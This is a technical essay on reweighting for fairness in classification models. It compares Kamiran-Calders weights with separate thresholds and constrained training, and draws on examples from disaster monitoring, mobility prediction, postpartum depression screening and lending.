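Suppose 200 of 1,000 people belong to a minority and the gap is 10 points. Changing 20 predictions in the minority closes the gap and lowers accuracy by 2 points. Closing it in the majority would take 80 changes and lower accuracy by 8 points. The correction that loses the least accuracy therefore puts every error on the smaller group. These errors are false positives, such as loans to people who will not repay, if that group has the lower base rate, and missed cases if it has the higher one.

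A bank that can make only a fixed number of loans has to make equally many errors of each kind. In the example, that means 16 wrong predictions in each group and a loss of 3.2 points. The general formula is

2 × (one group's share) × (other group's share) × (reduction in the gap)

In the Census Income dataset, a third of the people are women, and the base rates for men and women differ by 19.45 percentage points. An ideal model would lose at least 6.4 percentage points of accuracy if it had to give both groups positive predictions at the same rate, or 8.6 if the total number of positive predictions also had to stay the same.

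Real models lose less accuracy than this because many of their predictions are uncertain. Reversing the prediction for someone with a 95% chance of being positive adds 0.9 errors on average, but at 55% it adds only 0.1. A developer who sets a separate decision threshold for each group changes the least certain predictions first, so the loss starts near zero and grows faster as the gap closes. On Census Income, separate thresholds did considerably better than changing predictions at random. Kamiran and Calders treated them as the theoretical optimum but did not adopt them because they require the sensitive attribute at prediction time. Measured losses vary widely. FairBatch, for example, lost no accuracy on COMPAS but up to 9.1 points on synthetic data.

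When the labels are biased, a better model can have lower measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of the 200 minority members are creditworthy, but the records label only 60 of them creditworthy. A model that correctly approves all 100 would score 4 points lower than one that copies the records. Kamiran and Calders concede that it is debatable whether to insist on high accuracy in such cases. They still use accuracy because any other measure would need assumptions about which labels are wrong, and would favour methods built on the same assumptions.

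### 3,000 simulations with accurate labels

Accuracy can also mislead when every label is right, because it doesn't show which group bears the errors. Ionescu and colleagues measured this in simulated data. They generated each person's outcome from a known formula whose inputs were the person's group and three characteristics unrelated to it. Group B's base rate was always 10%. Group A's was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and group A made up either 20% or 50% of the data, which gives six conditions. In each condition, the researchers drew 10,000 people, trained models on 7,000 of them with and without Kamiran-Calders weights, and tested them on the other 3,000. They repeated this 3,000 times with six types of classifier.

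The weights changed almost nothing when the base rates were equal, but appeared to work well when they differed. In logistic regression, they roughly halved the demographic parity gap. The gap in false negative rates fell from 15.8 points to 2.6 when group A was a minority with the lower base rate, and from 10.3 to 2.1 when it was a minority with the higher base rate.

But when the minority had the higher base rate, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. That is about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. About 74% of the narrowing came from this increase, and only the remaining 26% from better results for the majority. Applied to 10,000 people, the published averages imply these counts:

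| | Minority (2,000 people, 270 cases) | Majority (8,000 people, 800 cases) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases without weights | 83 | 328 | 411 |
| Missed cases with weights | 99 | 311 | 410 |
| False alarms without weights | 65 | 210 | 275 |
| False alarms with weights | 51 | 227 | 278 |

The weights barely changed the total number of missed cases, but they moved about 16 of them from a group of 8,000 to a group of 2,000. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition. The minority's accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points in this example, because its false alarms decreased almost as much as its missed cases increased. Worst-group accuracy would therefore not have revealed this shift in missed cases either.

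The original gap came from the difference in base rates, not from bad data or a bad model. At the same decision threshold, the group with the higher base rate has more people scoring well above the threshold, so the model misses a smaller share of that group's cases. A developer who saw only the 10.3-point gap might have concluded that the model was unfair to the majority and reweighted the training data.

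The pattern held for all six classifiers, though its size varied. The table shows the change in the false negative rate.

| Classifier | Minority with the higher base rate | Majority with the higher base rate | Minority with the lower base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 points | +2.0 points | −11.2 points |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients | +6.2 points | +2.1 points | −11.5 points |
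| Neural network | +5.8 points | +1.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Random forest | +5.0 points | +1.4 points | −7.5 points |
| Decision tree | +4.5 points | +2.3 points | −4.3 points |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 points | +1.4 points | −5.4 points |

The last column shows why reweighting is well regarded. When the minority group has the lower base rate, reweighting sharply reduces that group's false negative rate and only slightly raises the majority's.

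The decision tree had the worst result. Without weights, its false negative rates for the majority and for a minority with a higher base rate were within 0.3 points of each other. With weights, the minority's rate was 4.3 points higher, while the majority's did not measurably change. The weights therefore created a gap without lowering either group's risk of being missed.

### How the weights shift each group's predicted risk

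The cause lies in the formula for Kamiran-Calders weights. Let π be the overall base rate and π_g the base rate of group g. The weight of a positive example in the group simplifies to π/π_g, and the weight of a negative example to (1 − π)/(1 − π_g). Weighting multiplies a person's odds of being positive, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of these two weights:

[π / (1 − π)] / [π_g / (1 − π_g)]

The ratio is the overall odds divided by the group's odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so everyone in the group has their log-odds shifted by

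logit(π) − logit(π_g), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The shift in log-odds is negative for a group whose base rate is above the overall rate and positive for a group whose base rate is below it. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the data and has a base rate of 13.5%, while the majority's is 10%. The overall rate is then 10.7%. The minority's shift is logit(0.107) − logit(0.135) = −2.12 + 1.86 = −0.26, and the majority's is −2.12 + 2.20 = +0.08. A minority member with a true risk of 55% gets a prediction of 48%, which is below a 50% threshold. At that threshold, the model flags minority members only when their true risk is above about 57%, and majority members when it is above 48%.

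The minority's shift is more than three times as large because the overall rate lies close to the majority's. Ionescu and colleagues' other conditions confirm the link between group size and harm:

| Group with the higher base rate | Its base rate | Other group's base rate | Shift in log-odds | Change in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 13.5% | 10% | −0.26 | +6.1 points | 82 |
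| 50% of the data | 13.5% | 10% | −0.16 | +3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% of the data | 10% | 7% | −0.18 | +5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% of the data | 10% | 7% | −0.07 | +2.0 points | 20 |

Shifts of similar size can harm one group more than another. In the two conditions with groups of equal size, the shifts were similar, but the false negative rate rose more in the group with a base rate of 10%. A larger share of that group's cases lay close to the threshold, so a similar shift pushed more of them below it.

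The formula also explains why the demographic parity gap only halved. In the simulation, being in group A added 0.7 to a person's log-odds compared with an otherwise identical person in group B. The two shifts together remove only 0.34 of this.

The result holds exactly only for a logistic regression that has the right form, no penalty on its coefficients, plenty of data and the group as an input. It holds approximately for the other classifiers.

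### When records undercount a group's cases

Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge that the same shift can partly correct for records that miss many of a group's cases, as in the earlier postpartum depression example. If the minority group's true base rate is 13.5% but the records show 7%, the weights raise its log-odds by 0.32, less than half of the 0.73 needed to match the true rate.

The developer cannot use error rates on the same records to tell which case applies, because a correct prediction of depression counts as a false alarm if the woman was never diagnosed. Checking the weights requires a sample with better labels, such as one in which everyone was screened.

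The simulations were also limited to one binary attribute, one reweighting method and one decision threshold, and the three other characteristics were unrelated to group. In real data, other columns usually carry information about race, and clinical models often leave race out. The weights then act through those columns, which makes their effect on each group harder to predict. The simulated outcomes were unusually easy to predict, with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.96. With a harder task, a different share of cases would lie near the threshold, so the 82 missed cases are not an estimate for any real hospital.

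The direction of the effect matches evidence from real patients. In the Los Angeles hospital's postpartum depression models, minority patients had the lower false negative rate before reweighting and a slightly higher one afterward.

### Compared with separate thresholds

For a logistic regression that includes group as a predictor, reweighting has almost the same effect as giving each group its own threshold, here 57% and 48%. But those thresholds depend on base rates, not on the error rates the developer wants to equalize, so setting thresholds directly gives more control. In the example with 10,000 people, the developer could leave the minority's threshold at 50% and lower the majority's until its false negative rate fell to 30.7%, the same as the minority's. The model would find about 82 more cases in the majority and still find every case it found before. It would also raise more than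 82 extra false alarms, because everyone newly flagged has a risk below 50%.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) judges fairness methods by the harm they do to performance as well as by the remaining gap. This solution meets that standard, but it is practical only where extra false alarms are acceptable and the law allows the model to use the sensitive attribute when making predictions.

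Thresholds can also do much more harm than weights, depending on the target. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compared Kamiran-Calders weights with thresholds for equalized odds on four prediction tasks from US census surveys. For each case in which a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least one point, Tomar checked the results for combinations of race and sex. A case counted as a hidden regression if the gap between combinations widened by at least one point or if accuracy for the worst-off combination fell by at least half a point.

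| | Weights | Equalized odds thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a narrower gap by race or sex | 4,346 | 15,147 |
| Hidden regressions among them | 29.6% | 94.2% |
| The same, using balanced accuracy | 26.0% | 74.6% |

Balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal influence, is the fairer comparison here because the thresholds were chosen to maximise it. Two ordinary models from separate runs of the same audit produced hidden regressions in 55.0% of cases, or 50.2% with balanced accuracy, so only the thresholds did worse than chance variation. The figure for weights was low, but they also narrowed a gap by a full point far less often.

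The thresholds reduced accuracy by 13.3 points for both the population and the worst-off combination. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-off combination. Tomar concludes that the thresholds made predictions worse across the population rather than moving harm onto one subgroup. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and demonstrate it on the Adult data, using standard examples from the guides to two popular toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn.

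Equalized odds tends to cause levelling down because it requires groups to match on two error rates at once. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 10%, a model can find 80% of cases in one group but only 60% in another. No threshold gives the second group 80% at the same false positive rate, so the first group has to come down to 60%. With more groups, the lowest detection rate is likely to be lower still. A developer who equalizes only false negative rates can lower the second group's threshold and accept more false positives there.

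Few developers would accept a 13-point loss in accuracy. Only 1.7% of the threshold cases in Tomar's audit kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model. Of those, 61.7% had a hidden regression, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 55.0% rate found when comparing ordinary models with each other.

### Compared with constrained training

Constrained training builds the fairness goal into the objective. A common version, described by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, minimises

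prediction loss + A × (gap between groups)

where the developer chooses A. The gap can be in positive predictions or in error rates, so the developer can aim at missed cases directly. The model does not need the attribute at prediction time. But the penalty falls whenever the gap does, even if one group is simply getting worse, so constrained training offers no protection against levelling down.

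The right value of A is hard to know in advance. Han and colleagues train two sets of parameters together, one for accuracy and one for fairness, so that any mixture of the two also works as a model. The developer can then try different mixtures and see where each group's errors start to rise. On average, this training took 36% longer than training a single model.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared all three approaches on Adult, COMPAS, a newer census dataset and simulated data, using 20 random seeds and three types of model. They focused mainly on synthetic training data with differential privacy, meaning artificial records generated with enough noise to limit what they reveal about any one person. In each comparison, they scored a model by its distance from perfect performance with no gap between groups.

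The better of two methods that adjust finished predictions beat the best of the methods that alter the training data, such as reweighting, in 72.8% of comparisons, and beat the best constrained method in 79.2%. One of the two reverses uncertain predictions near the threshold, and the other changes predictions at random, with probabilities calculated to equalize error rates. Reweighting was the most dependable of the methods that alter the data, but it improved demographic parity more than equal opportunity. The better of the two constrained methods kept performance high but narrowed the gaps only modestly.

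Adjusting predictions did better in these results, while weights did better in Tomar's, largely because the studies score methods differently. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's score improves when a gap narrows, whichever group's results changed, and they compared only two groups at a time. Across all the methods on private synthetic data, the equal opportunity gap shrank by an average of 11.9 points, but the gap in accuracy between groups grew by 2.0. In their study, adjusted predictions also did better by only 0.02 on a scale where 0 is perfect. That advantage may not carry over to real training data, where the added noise does not affect the weights.

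The evidence suggests that thresholds targeting only false negative rates suit a developer worried about missed cases, if the law permits them. If it doesn't, constrained training is the natural alternative. Reweighting is still attractive when the goal is equal positive rates, and when the developer cannot change the learning algorithm or the decision rule.

### Which types of model respond

In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, weighting had a stronger effect on logistic regression and the neural network than on tree-based models, partly because the tree-based models started with smaller gaps in false negative rates.

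Blow, Qian and colleagues (2024) tested the AI Fairness 360 version of reweighting on five types of model and found that it did not effectively improve fairness for one of them, k-nearest neighbours. These classifiers predict from the labels of the most similar people, and common implementations ignore training weights. Resampling does work for these classifiers, as Kamiran and Calders showed in their experiments with preferential sampling.

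The same study reports that a reweighted decision tree reached 100% balanced accuracy and no bias. That result is hard to believe for datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, where people with the same recorded characteristics can have different outcomes. A tree that had memorised its test cases would produce these figures, since a model that makes no errors has no gap in errors between groups.

### What to report

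The main item to report is a table like the one above for the 10,000 people. For each group, it should give the number of people and true cases, and the missed cases and false alarms with and without weights. Counts are needed because a rate may be based on very few people, and a gap between groups doesn't show which group gained. Each gap should be reported with its sign so that readers can see when it reverses, as the decision tree's did when it went from −0.3 to +4.3 points.

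Both models must be tested on the same people, none of whom influenced the training or the choice of weights. The test data must not carry the fairness weights, because they can hide a disparity in the model's predictions. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, a 2025 benchmark, reports that reweighting achieved perfect parity in all three of its datasets, but it measured parity in the weighted data, where the formula guarantees it. Weighted test data would be just as misleading. In the example with 10,000 people, the reweighted model flags 11.1% of the minority and 9.0% of the majority. Applying the weights to the test data would make that difference look smaller than 0.1 percentage points.

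Survey weights have a different purpose, which is to make a sample represent the population. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compared regularly updated models with unchanged ones on US census records. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points. With survey weights, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both cases.

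A method for comparing an old model with a new one also suits reweighting. For each group, the developer counts the people whom both models classify correctly, whom both get wrong, and whom only one gets right. This makes better use of a small test set than comparing two separate rates. A test set of 3,000 people like those in the simulations contains about 81 cases from the minority, so each model's false negative rate for that group is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, too much to detect an increase of 6 points. If five of the 81 cases change from found to missed and none change the other way, the paired comparison shows an increase of 6.2 points, with an approximate 95% interval from 1 to 11.

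Small samples also tend to make a gap look too large, because chance differences in either direction count as a gap. Ceross and Zhu calculate that when two groups have the same true rate of 50%, the average measured gap is 2.0 percentage points with 500 relevant cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, and 8.9 points with 25 and 100. If the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points, the measured gap will increase by only 3 points on average in the larger of these test sets. Averaging several such tests makes the result look more precise but doesn't remove the error.

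The method for computing intervals also affects the conclusions. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits and calculated intervals in two standard ways from the same resampled data. Switching methods raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 were conclusions that the gap had narrowed when it had not. A developer should therefore choose the method in advance, along with the smallest change worth acting on and the largest acceptable increase in any group's missed cases. If the interval includes changes on both sides of those limits, the developer should report the result as inconclusive.

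The developer should also repeat the comparison with several random seeds. In Tomar's audit, rerunning the procedure changed which method performed best in 53.8% of cases and often changed which combination of race and sex was worst off. Tomar left out combinations with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which removed about 6 of 18 on average. Such a rule is reasonable, but the report should list the excluded groups and their sizes. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools already require published audits to cover combinations of sex and ethnicity and to state the number of people whose group is unknown.

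## Results in disaster monitoring, mobility, health care and lending

The disaster, mobility and health care studies below used stored records, and none shows what happened once people acted on a reweighted model's predictions. The model that came closest to being used in practice predicts postpartum depression. Its developers tried reweighting but decided against it.

### Who is missing from disaster data

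Emergency managers use tweets, phone locations and hotline reports to find where a disaster has hit hardest. These sources overrepresent people who own a smartphone and have a working connection. *Bridging the Urban Divide* (Ma, Kamili and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that White users were overrepresented in Twitter discussions of disasters, relative to the population, and Black and Hispanic users were underrepresented.

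Esparza, Farahmand and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness*, compared flood reports with damage claims made to FEMA, the US disaster agency, for Tropical Storm Imelda in Houston in 2019 and Hurricane Ida in New York in 2021. The reports came from 311, a city hotline, and Waze, a navigation app on which drivers flag flooded roads. The researchers looked for mismatches between reports and damage, such as heavy damage in a place surrounded by few reports, and found them in areas where minority populations live. However, damage claims are an imperfect measure of damage because people have to file them.

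A developer who keeps only reports in the obvious category can also lose most of the relevant data before computing any weights. In Houston, only 407 of 1,615 flood-related calls were labeled "flooding", while the rest concerned drainage, debris or cleanup. In New York, 80% of flood-related calls concerned sewers.

### The Hurricane Harvey audit

Missing data can also make a model look fair. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017 and callers could not get through to 911, many people asked for rescue on social media. A 2023 audit, *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest*, trained a model without fairness weights to predict the number of requests per 1,000 households in each census block group, a small neighbourhood unit.

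The audit tested the model against nine measures of social vulnerability and internet access. For each measure, it computed three ratios that compare how well one can guess, with and without certain information such as the model's predictions, whether an area is vulnerable. A ratio of 1 means the information doesn't help. Of the 27 ratios, 26 were within 0.03 of 1, and the other was 1.12, below the accepted limit of 1.25.

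This is weak evidence of fairness, because the model explained only 19% of the variation in request rates. A model that predicts requests this poorly is also likely to make predictions that have little relation to who lives in an area. When the researchers applied the same test to a well-known set of Boston house prices, where the model explained 88% of the variation, one of the ratios for race was 11.45.

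A bigger problem is that the researchers could train the model on only 534 of 3,017 block groups, because the others had no recorded requests. Many socially vulnerable areas had few or none. The audit therefore tested whether the model was fair to people who managed to ask for help. Reweighting could not have fixed this, because it can't be applied to areas with no examples. The comparison groups were also broad, with the least vulnerable quarter of areas in one and all the rest in the other, so the poorest neighbourhoods were grouped with average ones.

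### Weighting tweets by the places they come from

Ma and colleagues weight tweets to make up for uneven coverage, as does a thesis from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both base the weights on characteristics of places, and neither sets nor updates them directly by people's race or income.

Ma and colleagues used 28,267 tweets from 29 Californian cities, posted in January 2025, when wildfires burned around Los Angeles. Their model classifies a tweet as negative, neutral or positive from its text and from data on travel in that city. They first trained one model for all cities and then adapted it to each city in turn. Because a small city may have only a handful of labelled tweets, its version also learns from tweets posted in similar cities. The city's own tweets have a weight of 1, and each tweet from a similar city j has the weight

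α_j = e^(γ s_j) / Σ_k e^(γ s_k)

where s_j is the similarity between the two cities, γ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest matches, and the sum covers all the similar cities chosen. With γ = 5 and similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A city with many tweets can still outweigh the target city, because the weight applies to each tweet rather than to the city as a whole. If the target city has 20 tweets and the least similar of the three cities has 1,000, the tweets borrowed from that city have a combined weight of 90, compared with 20 for the target city's own tweets.

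The similarity score comes from a network that takes each city's socioeconomic data and wildfire risk as input. But the researchers trained it to place cities close together when their wildfire risk is similar, so a rich city and a poor one with the same risk can count as a close match.

The table compares the adapted model with the single model for all cities. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the tweets in a class and wrongly includes fewer others.

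| Measure | One model for all cities | Adapted to each city |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| F1, average of the three classes | 0.555 | 0.592 |
| F1, negative tweets | 0.479 | 0.440 |
| F1, neutral tweets | 0.852 | 0.869 |
| F1, positive tweets | 0.333 | 0.468 |

The average improved, but the model became worse at recognising negative tweets, which are most likely to express fear or need. Mistral, a general language model used as a baseline, scored 0.538 on them. The weights may not have caused the improvement, because the adapted model learns from both a city's own tweets and weighted tweets from elsewhere, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

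As evidence of fairness, Ma and colleagues show that borrowing tweets from other cities gives small cities a fuller mix of sentiment in their training data. Merced's training tweets went from 50% negative and none positive to 39% negative and 34% positive. The new mix is not necessarily more accurate, since people in other cities wrote the added tweets.

The researchers scored each city from −1, when all its non-neutral tweets are negative, to 1, when they are all positive. Mistral gave Altadena a score of −0.65 and Malibu, a wealthy coastal city that also burned, −0.58. The adapted model gave Altadena about −0.4 and Malibu −0.70. There is no independent measure of how residents felt, so either ranking could be right. But an agency that gave priority to the most negative scores would now put Malibu ahead of Altadena. Most of those who died in the Eaton fire lived in a predominantly Black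 part of Altadena that reportedly got evacuation orders hours later than areas to the east.

The Wisconsin project is a master's thesis by Dhakal (2025), *Mitigation of Spatial Bias in Social Media Data for Disaster Relief*. It weights each tweet about Hurricane Sandy in New York City individually so that the weighted tweets more evenly cover the city's physical conditions, including building density, elevation, distance from the shore and a satellite index of surface water. The better of two search methods raised the overall similarity score from 0.679 to 0.895 and the score for the water index from 0.605 to 0.948.

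The search was designed to raise those scores, so they are not independent evidence that the map improved. The weighted map's close agreement with FEMA's official flood data is better evidence. But weighting by physical features can't correct a social imbalance between physically similar places. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same elevation, building density and exposure to water, but the richer one sends 90 tweets and the poorer one sends 10. Every tweet gets about the same weight, so the poorer neighbourhood supplies only a tenth of the total.

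In *Toward Equitable Recovery*, Yesmin and Akter (2025) changed the training objective instead of reweighting the data. Their model predicts damage from the 2022 floods in Bangladesh while a second network predicts the district, and training penalises the model when the district prediction is correct. The largest difference between districts in average predicted damage fell by 41.6%. However, the floods hit some districts much harder than others, so more equal predictions are not necessarily better. The test set had only 17 areas, and the paper gives two incompatible sets of figures for errors by region.

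### Fairness-guided incremental sampling

Mobility prediction models use a person's past movements to predict where they will go next. *Mind the Gaps* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sampling method for companies that buy or collect movement data in stages. A prediction counts as correct if the person visits at least one of the model's 20 suggested places within a week.

The method, fairness-guided incremental sampling, works as follows:

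1. Start with no users in the training data and assume an accuracy of 10% for every group.
2. Give each user in group g who is not yet in the data a sampling weight proportional to [z_g (x_g + 1)]^(−β), where z_g is the model's accuracy for the group and x_g is the number of its members already in the data.
3. Draw 50 users, update the counts and recompute the weights. Repeat until the batch has 1,000 users.
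4. Train a new model on everyone collected so far and measure its accuracy for each group.
5. Return to step 2 with the new accuracies. The experiments used ten batches, or 10,000 users.

The parameter β sets how strongly the method favours groups with low accuracy or few members in the data. Suppose group A has 400 users and 50% accuracy, and group B has 100 users and 40% accuracy. With β = 0, the method is equally likely to pick any remaining user next. With β = 1, it is about five times as likely to pick a given user from B as one from A, and with β = 2, about 25 times as likely.

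The experiments used data from Tarrant County, Texas, and two kinds of model. MetaPath2Vec represents users and locations as points in a shared space based on who visited what, and the transformer processes each user's visits in order. The table gives accuracy after the tenth batch. Total disparity is the sum of the differences in accuracy between all six pairs of groups. The paper calls this measure "Total Demographic Parity Violations", although demographic parity normally compares rates of positive predictions.

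| Group | MetaPath2Vec, β = 0 | MetaPath2Vec, β = 100 | Transformer, β = 0 | Transformer, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6% | 52.3% | 29.9% | 29.7% |
| Hispanic | 48.8% | 49.3% | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| Black | 46.4% | 48.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Asian | 45.0% | 47.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Everyone | 50.1% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Total disparity | 25.2 points | 15.8 points | 21.2 points | 19.6 points |

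Early in training, the method reduced total disparity by up to 50% for MetaPath2Vec and 30% for the transformer. By the last batch, the reductions were about 35% and 10%. Most of MetaPath2Vec's improvement came from better predictions for the Asian and Black groups, while the White group lost only 0.3 points. The transformer's changes for individual groups were about the size of their margins of error.

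### What the equal accuracy by the fourth batch implies

High values of β slightly lowered overall accuracy at first, but by the fourth batch accuracy was about the same for all values of β. The method reduced disparity most while it was still lowering accuracy. Part of that reduction remained after 4,000 users, when accuracy was no longer lower.

The benefit should keep shrinking as the data grow. The county had 170,000 users, and a developer who collected data from all of them would have the same training set whatever the value of β. The method is useful when a developer can afford to collect only some of the data, and much less useful to a company that already has everyone's.

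The plateau also suggests that a shortage of data explains only part of the disparity. At β = 100, the next user nearly always comes from the group with the smallest product of accuracy and count, so each group's share of the data ends up inversely proportional to its accuracy. With the MetaPath2Vec accuracies in the table, every group would supply between 23% and 26% of the users, yet accuracy was still 4.9 points higher for the White group than for the Asian group. Some movements may be harder to predict. Kumar and colleagues found lower accuracy in central Dallas and Houston than in the suburbs, and suggest that dense city centres offer too many nearby places to choose from.

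Because the shares are so even, the method may not need accuracy estimates. Drawing equal numbers from each group would produce almost the same data without training and testing a model after every batch. The experiments compared different values of β but did not compare them with this simpler rule.

A greater uncertainty is who the groups are. The phone data did not include race, so Kumar and colleagues sorted users into four clusters by their movement patterns. They forced the clusters to match the sizes of the four racial groups in census data for each ZIP code area. The program assigns user i to the cluster with the lowest value of

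(distance from the cluster's centre)² + λ_g

and raises λ_g when a cluster is too large. It tries all 24 ways of matching the four sizes to the clusters and keeps the one with the tightest clusters. A cluster becomes the "Black" group because it has the right size, not because anything links its members to Black residents.

The researchers argue that the clusters are meaningful because accuracy was higher for the White and Hispanic groups than for the other two, as in their statewide audit. But these are also the two largest groups. Ordinary sampling gives a model more training examples from large clusters, so it may predict them better regardless of their members' race. The clustering also uses movement data, which a company that pays for each user's history would not have before deciding whom to sample.

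### When race and income describe a neighbourhood

The statewide audit covered 4.9 million users and estimated race differently. For each area r, let a_r be the model's accuracy, n_r the number of users, and p_gr the share of residents who belong to group g. The estimated accuracy for the group is

z_g = Σ_r a_r n_r p_gr / Σ_r n_r p_gr

This gave 39.0% for White, 35.5% for Hispanic, 34.6% for Asian and 33.5% for Black users. The method is the fractional counting that Chen and colleagues tested on mortgage data, and it produces the same kind of error if the model is more accurate for one group than for another within an area. Statisticians call this problem ecological inference.

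Suppose two areas have 1,000 users each. The first is 80% White and 20% Black, and accuracy there is 40%. The second is 20% White and 80% Black, and accuracy there is 30%. The formula gives an accuracy of 38% for White users and 32% for Black users, a gap of 6 percentage points. The table shows the true gap under different assumptions about how accuracy differs by race within each area.

| Accuracy for Black users compared with White users in the same area | True gap between White and Black users |
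|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 9.2 points |
| Equal | 6.0 points |
| 5 points higher | 2.8 points |
| 10 points higher | −0.4 points |

All four cases produce the same averages for the two areas, so they can't be distinguished using area-level data. Weights based on these averages can therefore be too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. The same problem arises with income, because giving more weight to everyone in a poor neighbourhood also gives more weight to its well-paid residents and leaves poor families in rich neighbourhoods with less.

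Measured disparity also depends on how the map is divided. When Kumar and colleagues used counties instead of ZIP code areas, total disparity fell from 17.4 points to 10.2, although the model and its predictions had not changed. Counties mix more people together, which hides local differences. *Fairness-Aware Deep Learning in Space*, by He, Chen and colleagues, shows that redrawing boundaries can change whether a model appears fair. If a model is always right in the western half of a region and always wrong in the eastern half, dividing the region into east and west reveals a gap of 100 points, while dividing it into north and south reveals no gap.

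He and colleagues suggest averaging the fairness measure over several maps. They also describe a method for mapping crops from satellite images. Before each pass through the data, the program compares the model's performance in each area with an expected level. The area that falls furthest short gets the full learning rate, and areas at or above the expected level get a rate of zero. The learning rate works like an adaptive weight, since a higher rate gives an area's examples more influence. To cover several maps, the program picks one at random for each pass.

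Area-level attributes fit some decisions better than others. An agency sending out rescue boats chooses between places, so it makes sense to compare the model's errors in poor and rich areas. A lender or clinic decides about individuals, so it also needs to know how the model's predictions differ between groups within an area.

### Postpartum depression models on patients' records

In health care, which group's positive cases get more weight depends on the label. Reweighting gave more influence to Black women's diagnoses in the Medicaid records that Park and colleagues used, but to white patients' positive screens at the Los Angeles hospital.

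The review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* lists results that match Park and colleagues' and adds error rates. The gap in true positive rates narrowed from 19 points to 2, and from 11 points to 2 for a model that predicted the use of mental health services.

In Los Angeles, reweighting made the models slightly worse at ranking patients by risk. Wong and colleagues found that the AUC fell in all six combinations of model and questionnaire, by 0.004 to 0.026. The largest drop was from 0.635 to 0.609. (One sentence in the paper swaps the results with and without weights, but its table is clear.) The models were weak even before reweighting, since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When medical records are such poor predictors of the outcome, a model that also uses race can change many predictions by race without losing much accuracy.

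*Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a much stronger model and reached a different conclusion about the drawbacks of reweighting. The model was a logistic regression that a health system planned to build into its patient records. It would flag patients at risk of postpartum depression at childbirth so that clinicians could offer education, social work referrals or lifestyle counselling. In the medical centre's 2019 data on 8,007 deliveries, non-white patients were diagnosed about half as often as white patients. In a research network's data on 37,673 patients, the rates were almost equal.

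The team compared the original model with versions trained without race and versions trained with Kamiran-Calders weights. They classified everyone with a predicted risk above 30% as positive.

| Data | Model | True positive rate | Share of flagged patients with a diagnosis | Non-white patients' rate of positive predictions, relative to white patients' | Non-white minus white true positive rate |
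|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical centre, 2019 | Original | 95% | 48% | 0.40 | −5.6 points |
| Medical centre, 2019 | Race removed | 94% | 70% | 0.49 | −4.5 points |
| Medical centre, 2019 | Reweighted | 66% | 75% | 0.49 | −5.6 points |
| Research network | Original | 95% | 49% | 0.93 | −6.8 points |
| Research network | Race removed | 94% | 60% | 1.03 | +2.0 points |
| Research network | Reweighted | 64% | 67% | 1.35 | +8.9 points |

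Among the 788 patients with a diagnosis in 2019, the model without race missed about 47 and the reweighted model about 268. Despite the extra missed cases, reweighting did not improve the ratio of positive predictions, which was 0.49 with both models. In the research network, the weights overcorrected and made positive predictions more common for non-white patients, probably because the developers had calculated them for a population in which white patients had more diagnoses. Other versions, with weights based on a published rate of one case in seven, still found only 71% to 73% of cases.

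The weights may not have caused all the missed cases. The AUC stayed at 0.96 in the 2019 data, so the reweighted model ranked patients about as well as the original, but it flagged only about 9% of them, compared with 19% for the original and 13% for the model without race. Kamiran-Calders weights keep the overall share of positive cases the same, so they would not normally cause such a drop. Something else about the retraining may have changed the scores. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold so that all of them flagged the same number of patients.

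Liu and colleagues chose the model without race because they considered a missed case worse than an unnecessary referral. Reviewers in the health system also doubted that clinicians, who would see the main reasons for each prediction, could interpret race as one of them. But this choice leaves most of the gap in positive predictions. If non-white patients' lower rate of diagnosis reflects missed cases, as the researchers acknowledge it might, the model will continue that pattern. Reweighting could help in that situation. It increased missed cases in the minority in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, but those simulations used accurate labels.

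Even this evaluation used stored records. The team's later paper, *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, still describes it as preparation for clinical use.

### Approvals and defaults in lending

The effect of reweighting in lending depends on whether the training labels record whom the lender approved or who repaid. If they record approvals, weights can offset past discrimination. Ionescu and colleagues cite evidence that mortgage algorithms tend to approve fewer minority applicants even when the system is supposed to ignore race. They compare mortgage approval to their simulations of a minority with a lower base rate, in which reweighting helped the minority. But they note that the simulations did not model discrimination in the labels, so the results do not test reweighting on lending data.

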